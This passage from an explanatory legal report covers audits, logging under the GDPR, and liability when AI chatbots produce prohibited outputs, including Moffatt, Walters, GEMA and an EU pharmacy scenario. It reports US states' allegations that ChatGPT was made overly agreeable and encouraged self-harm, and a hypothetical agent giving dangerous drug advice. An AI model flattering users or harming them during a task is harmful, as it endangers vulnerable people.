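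California has the most specific audit requirement of the three. Its law on children's use of companion chatbots, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an independent audit by 1 January 2029 or before a chatbot's public launch, whichever is later. It then requires another every two years, plus an extra one before any major change that raises the risk to children. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

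The auditor must report whether the company set up suitable policies and followed them, how it tested its safeguards, and where it departed from the law. The company sends a summary to the attorney general and publishes a shorter one. The attorney general can demand the full report with cause, but it stays confidential. The law sets no maximum leak rate, so an auditor could find every procedure in order at a company whose chatbot still fails fairly often.

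SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on the outcome of another bill, AB 1405. AB 1405 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The version that probably applies as a result does not require the lead auditor to sign under penalty of perjury and omits SB 1119's own rules on auditors' independence. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, and a companion law, SB 813, sets up a wider framework for independent AI audits, according to Richard Ramos's report on their signing.

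### Full logs and personal data

Auditors would like to see everything an agent read, wrote and did, but a log of every conversation with a bank's customers would be one of the most sensitive files the bank has. The GDPR requires companies both to be able to demonstrate compliance (Article 5(2)) and to keep only the personal data they need, for no longer than necessary (Article 5(1)).

C-Trace shows how the duty to keep records can conflict with the duty to erase personal data. Its audit log keeps blocked events as well as permitted ones. Suppose a customer asks the shop to erase her data, and the agent later tries to read out her address. C-Trace blocks the message but logs the attempt, so the log may now contain the address. The right to erasure has exceptions for legal duties and legal claims, but they cover only the data a company needs for those purposes.

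Some laws require companies to keep records. Under SB 1119, if a company knows that a child has seriously harmed herself because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and may not delete her account during that time.

Elsewhere, a company can log less. To repeat C-Trace's checks, an auditor needs the categories of data, the purpose, the order of events and a code that stands for the customer, but not her address. However, an auditor with only the labels can't tell whether the extractor chose them correctly, and wrong labels are the system's main weakness. A reasonable compromise is to keep the short records for years and the full text of a random sample for a few weeks, long enough to check the labels.

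A company can delete a record without breaking a hash chain. In KNOX's formula, the chain depends on m_i, the hash of the record, so the company can delete the record, keep m_i, and still compute the signed final value. The auditor can see that the record existed and that nobody altered the others, but can't read the deleted one. The company should therefore store the verdict and the customer's words as separate records, so that it can delete the words and still show the verdict.

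A hash of something short, such as an email address, can still reveal it, because anyone who suspects a particular address can hash it and compare the hashes. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the record.

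## Who is liable when a prohibited output gets through

The records a company keeps for its auditor can also be used as evidence in court. When a prohibited output reaches a customer, a regulator may fine the company and the person harmed may sue it, sometimes over the same output. Having had a reasonable constraint in place is a good defense against some of these claims but makes almost no difference to others.

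| Kind of claim | What the other side has to show | Does a reasonable constraint help? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory penalty | A breach of the particular rule | It depends on the rule, but it often reduces the penalty |
| Negligence, including negligent misrepresentation | Carelessness that caused a loss | Yes, it is the main defence |
| Defamation in the US | A false and damaging statement of fact, and some degree of fault | Yes |
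| Misleading consumers | A false impression of the product | Only if the company described the constraint accurately |
| Copyright in Germany | Use of a work without permission | Not against an injunction, but possibly against damages |
| Strict product liability | A defective product that caused the harm | Not by itself |

### Penalties

Liability can vary even within one statute. Under section 23 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act, a company that gives investment advice without authorisation commits a crime, but it has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. An AI company that had carefully filtered its chatbot's answers could try to rely on this defence. Under section 26, however, the company usually cannot enforce an agreement it made through the unauthorised activity against the customer, and she can get her money back, unless a court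 thinks it fair to uphold the agreement.

Under the GDPR, an authority can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, as the EU's Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023). This rule would apply to any fine resulting from noyb's complaints against OpenAI. People can also claim compensation. In a 2023 case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court held that a leak alone does not prove that security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove its measures were appropriate. A company whose own agent discloses a customer's data is probably in a weaker position, since it has no outside attacker to blame.

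### A chatbot's promise of a refund

The best-known decision on a deployer's liability involved about 800 Canadian dollars. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its reply linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought tickets there and back and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada refused.

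In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated a customer's claim over a chatbot's wrong answer as negligent misrepresentation. This requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer on a page the chatbot linked to, since customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another.

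The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The airline said it would comply.

The standard was reasonable care, so a deployer could defend itself with evidence that it had tested its chatbot on questions about refunds. Air Canada offered no such evidence, did not explain what kind of chatbot it used, and relied on contract terms without producing them. The case is therefore a poor guide to how a careful deployer would fare, and other courts don't have to follow it.

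### A false accusation with a warning attached

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. ChatGPT also placed him in a nonexistent case, *Gottlieb v. Walters*, according to Walters in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*. Riehl discovered the mistake within 90 minutes and never published the accusation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

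Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025, and each of her reasons was sufficient on its own. The first was that the output did not communicate "actual facts" to its reader, Riehl. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her reasoning that Riehl knew ChatGPT could produce fiction, had seen repeated warnings about errors, and would not have believed the output without checking it.

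The second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. According to the ABA Journal, he argued that a prudent man would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for any error, however careful it had been, which would be strict liability instead of negligence. She also found no actual malice, which American law requires a public figure to prove. Actual malice means making a statement while knowing it is false or seriously doubting it. Finally, Walters had suffered no actual damages.

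The warnings worked because of who read them. If an employer had asked ChatGPT about a job applicant, believed a false answer and rejected the applicant, the first and third reasons would be much weaker. The second would still protect OpenAI if it had taken reasonable care.

German courts may give disclaimers less weight. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok made a false claim about how the campaign group Campact is funded. The court treated the claim as xAI's own statement. Such an injunction does not require negligence.

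### Nine German songs

OpenAI did much worse before the Munich Regional Court in *GEMA v. OpenAI* (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). Lawyers for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, asked ChatGPT for the words of nine songs, using plain questions such as "What are the lyrics of [title]?" with web search switched off. GPT-4 and GPT-4o produced recognisable lyrics, often mixed with invented lines.

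OpenAI argued that it took many measures to stop its models repeating training text, that nobody could prevent this completely, and that the user who types a question is responsible for the answer. The court held OpenAI liable both because the models contained copies of the lyrics and because OpenAI copied the lyrics and made them available to the public through the outputs. It reasoned that OpenAI controlled the output in response to such simple questions because it had chosen the training data and designed the models. The court suggested that the result might differ if a user had provoked the output, which could help a provider whose model reproduces training text only after a jailbreak.

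The court found that small fragments of lyrics could infringe. For the song "Männer", it relied on four lines totaling 15 words, so a filter that blocked only complete lyrics would have missed part of the infringement.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must also disclose how often it used the lyrics and what it earned from them, and pay damages that the court has not yet calculated. The court rejected GEMA's claim that attributing distorted lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights.

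OpenAI's safeguards did not protect it from the injunction because German copyright law allows injunctions without fault. Damages do require fault, and the court found OpenAI at least negligent. The court also refused OpenAI a six-month grace period. OpenAI had received a warning letter more than a year earlier and said it needed only six months to train a new model. Better safeguards could still help OpenAI avoid future fines, because German courts fine a company for breaching an injunction only if it was at fault.

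OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that the appeal was still undecided on 31 July 2026, when the lower court also ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno. The Suno judgment (LG München I, 2026) records that GEMA's side entered an identical prompt 176 times for one song and chose the output that showed the infringement most plainly. GEMA maintained that its other attempts also produced infringing music. The court prohibited the chosen outputs despite this selection, so a provider probably can't defeat an injunction by showing that its model infringes only occasionally. The Suno judgment is not final either.

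### Claims that no court has decided

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion. They also allege that it reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages users to harm themselves or others. The states want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, along with civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values.

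OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also quotes the company's statement that "no system can be perfect". Florida had already sued the company in June, and British Columbia in September.

The eight suits rely on state consumer protection laws and accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. This makes OpenAI's safeguards a weaker defence than they would be in a negligence case. A company that tells parents its filter blocks talk of self-harm may be misleading them if the filter misses one conversation in ten, even if the filter itself is reasonable. The potential sums are large. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's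 safety.

Heute's *Klaus vertraute auf ChatGPT* (2026) reports a smaller claim against OpenAI from Denmark, by a 60-year-old man who allegedly stopped paying his rent on ChatGPT's advice and is now homeless. In a negligence claim he would probably have to show that ChatGPT gave this advice, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he would otherwise have kept his home. Reasonable reliance may be hard to prove. Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares, whereas OpenAI is not the man's landlord and warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

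### Liability without negligence

A company that has taken reasonable precautions is still liable for the remaining leaks under strict liability, but not under negligence. To decide what counts as negligent, American courts sometimes use a test from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under this test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If an agent causes 50 harmful leaks a year, each costing someone €2,000, the company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that would prevent them all for less than €100,000 a year.

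| | Yearly cost | Leaks left | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | €0 | 50 | €100,000 |
| Good filter | €30,000 | 5 | €10,000 |
| Excellent filter | €130,000 | 2 | €4,000 |

The good filter costs €30,000 and prevents €90,000 of harm, so leaving it out is negligent. The excellent filter costs another €100,000 and prevents only €6,000 more, so a reasonable company can do without it. If the company uses the good filter, the people harmed by the five remaining leaks have no claim in negligence. Under strict liability, the company owes them €10,000 if they can show that the product was defective.

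The EU's new strict liability rules, set out in Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the Product Liability Directive), cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial update can make an older product count as new. Software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud, except for free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity.

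A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. For a language agent, this could include test results, filter settings and action logs. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court then has to presume a defect in any of these cases:

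- The company fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any presumption.

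The Directive has no general defence of reasonable care. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the company's control, unless a country has removed that defence. This defence will rarely help when a prohibited output gets through, since developers already know that filters miss some of them.

Most of the prohibitions in earlier sections fall outside the Directive, because it provides compensation only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy by themselves. Losses from an unlawful investment tip would not qualify, and the Danish tenant's loss probably would not either. Harm caused by dangerous medical advice or encouragement of self-harm could qualify.

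Even then, the company may argue that its chatbot only supplied information, which the Directive's preamble says is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A claimant could reply that software generated the advice for her personally and that the software's design lacked a working safeguard. This argument seems stronger than the newspaper reader's, but no court has settled the point.

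New Jersey may pass a similar rule that applies only to chatbots. *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, from the privacy group EPIC, describes Assembly Bill A5607, which would expressly allow product liability claims against chatbot providers and set content and privacy requirements. Supporters say the bill is based on a model bill that EPIC helped write. Legislators introduced A5607 on 5 October 2026, and a committee approved it on 19 October and sent it to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. It was not yet law on 9 November.

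Strict liability could be less strict in New Jersey than it sounds. Under the state's existing product liability law, a manufacturer usually has a defence against a design claim if no practical alternative would have prevented the harm without spoiling the product. If that defence also applies to chatbots, the parties will argue over whether a better filter was available and how many useful answers it would have blocked.

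### One leak and three companies

Suppose a pharmacy in the EU runs an agent under its own name, using a provider's model and another company's filter. National law reserves individual advice on medicines for pharmacists, and the pharmacy bought the filter to stop the agent from giving it. A customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to use for a headache, and the agent tells her that ibuprofen is fine. The filter lets the reply through. She takes the ibuprofen, the combination causes a stomach bleed, and her losses come to €200,000.

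Under the Directive, the pharmacy counts as the manufacturer because it offers the agent under its own name. The provider and the filter vendor can also be liable, as component makers, if a defect in their component made the agent defective. Each liable company owes the customer the full amount, so she can claim all of it from any one of them. How the companies then divide the cost will depend largely on who controlled what failed.

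| Why the reply got through | Who controlled this | Likely result between the companies |
|---|---|---|
| The filter missed a plain case of the advice it was sold to block | Vendor | The pharmacy can try to recover its payment from the vendor |
| The pharmacy had raised the filter's threshold after complaints about blocked replies | Pharmacy | The vendor can argue that its component worked as configured |
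| The provider changed the model overnight, and the new one worded its advice in a way the filter missed | Provider | It depends on whether the provider had promised notice, and on how safe the new model was |

Contracts can change this division but not the customer's rights, so she can still sue the vendor herself. If the vendor's contract limits its liability to one year's fee of €30,000, the pharmacy may have to bear the other €170,000 even if the filter alone was at fault. The Directive also lets the pharmacy agree in advance not to recover anything from a vendor that is a small company.

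American law can similarly hold the maker of a component liable. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over a teenager's death, the judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component of the chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

Penalties are harder to pass on. If the agent had revealed the customer's prescriptions, the data protection authority would look first to the pharmacy, which decides why and how to use her data. In a 2023 case about a Lithuanian health app, the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority can fine such a company for what a contractor did on its behalf. A deployer's contracts should therefore give it control over the constraint as well as a right to compensation. It needs notice of model changes, access to the filter's logs and the ability to switch the agent off.

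### Whether a filter proves care or knowledge

The pharmacy's lawyer will present the filter as proof of care, but the customer's lawyer can reply that buying it shows the pharmacy knew the agent might give dangerous advice.

*Walters* supports the pharmacy's side. OpenAI's warnings and its work to reduce errors counted in its favour, and the think tank AEI (2025) welcomed the ruling because it rewards companies for doing both. If courts treated every safeguard as an admission, companies would have a reason to install fewer. The same concern underlies an American rule of evidence that generally stops a claimant from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, though that rule does not cover a filter installed before the accident.

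*GEMA* gives the other side some support. The Munich court based its finding of negligence partly on a 2021 study that extracted memorised text from an OpenAI model. OpenAI had confirmed the results, and one of its employees had co-written the study. The court concluded that OpenAI had known for years that its models could infringe copyright. But this knowledge came from research, so OpenAI would have had it even without safeguards.

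The argument from knowledge is therefore weaker than it looks in most negligence cases. Negligence covers risks that a company should have known about, and any company that deploys a language model should know that it can produce prohibited outputs. A deployer without a filter would be just as aware of the risk and would have done less about it. General awareness is also not enough where the law requires knowledge of a particular falsehood. Cason found no actual malice even though OpenAI knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents things.

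A filter's logs can damage the pharmacy's defense far more than the filter itself. Suppose the filter had flagged 40 answers about doses each week, and the staff had raised the threshold without reading them because customers were complaining. The logs would show that the pharmacy had been warned of this specific danger and had made the leak more likely. If the staff had instead read the 40 answers, found that 38 were harmless, and changed only the rule that had flagged those 38, the same logs would be good evidence of care.
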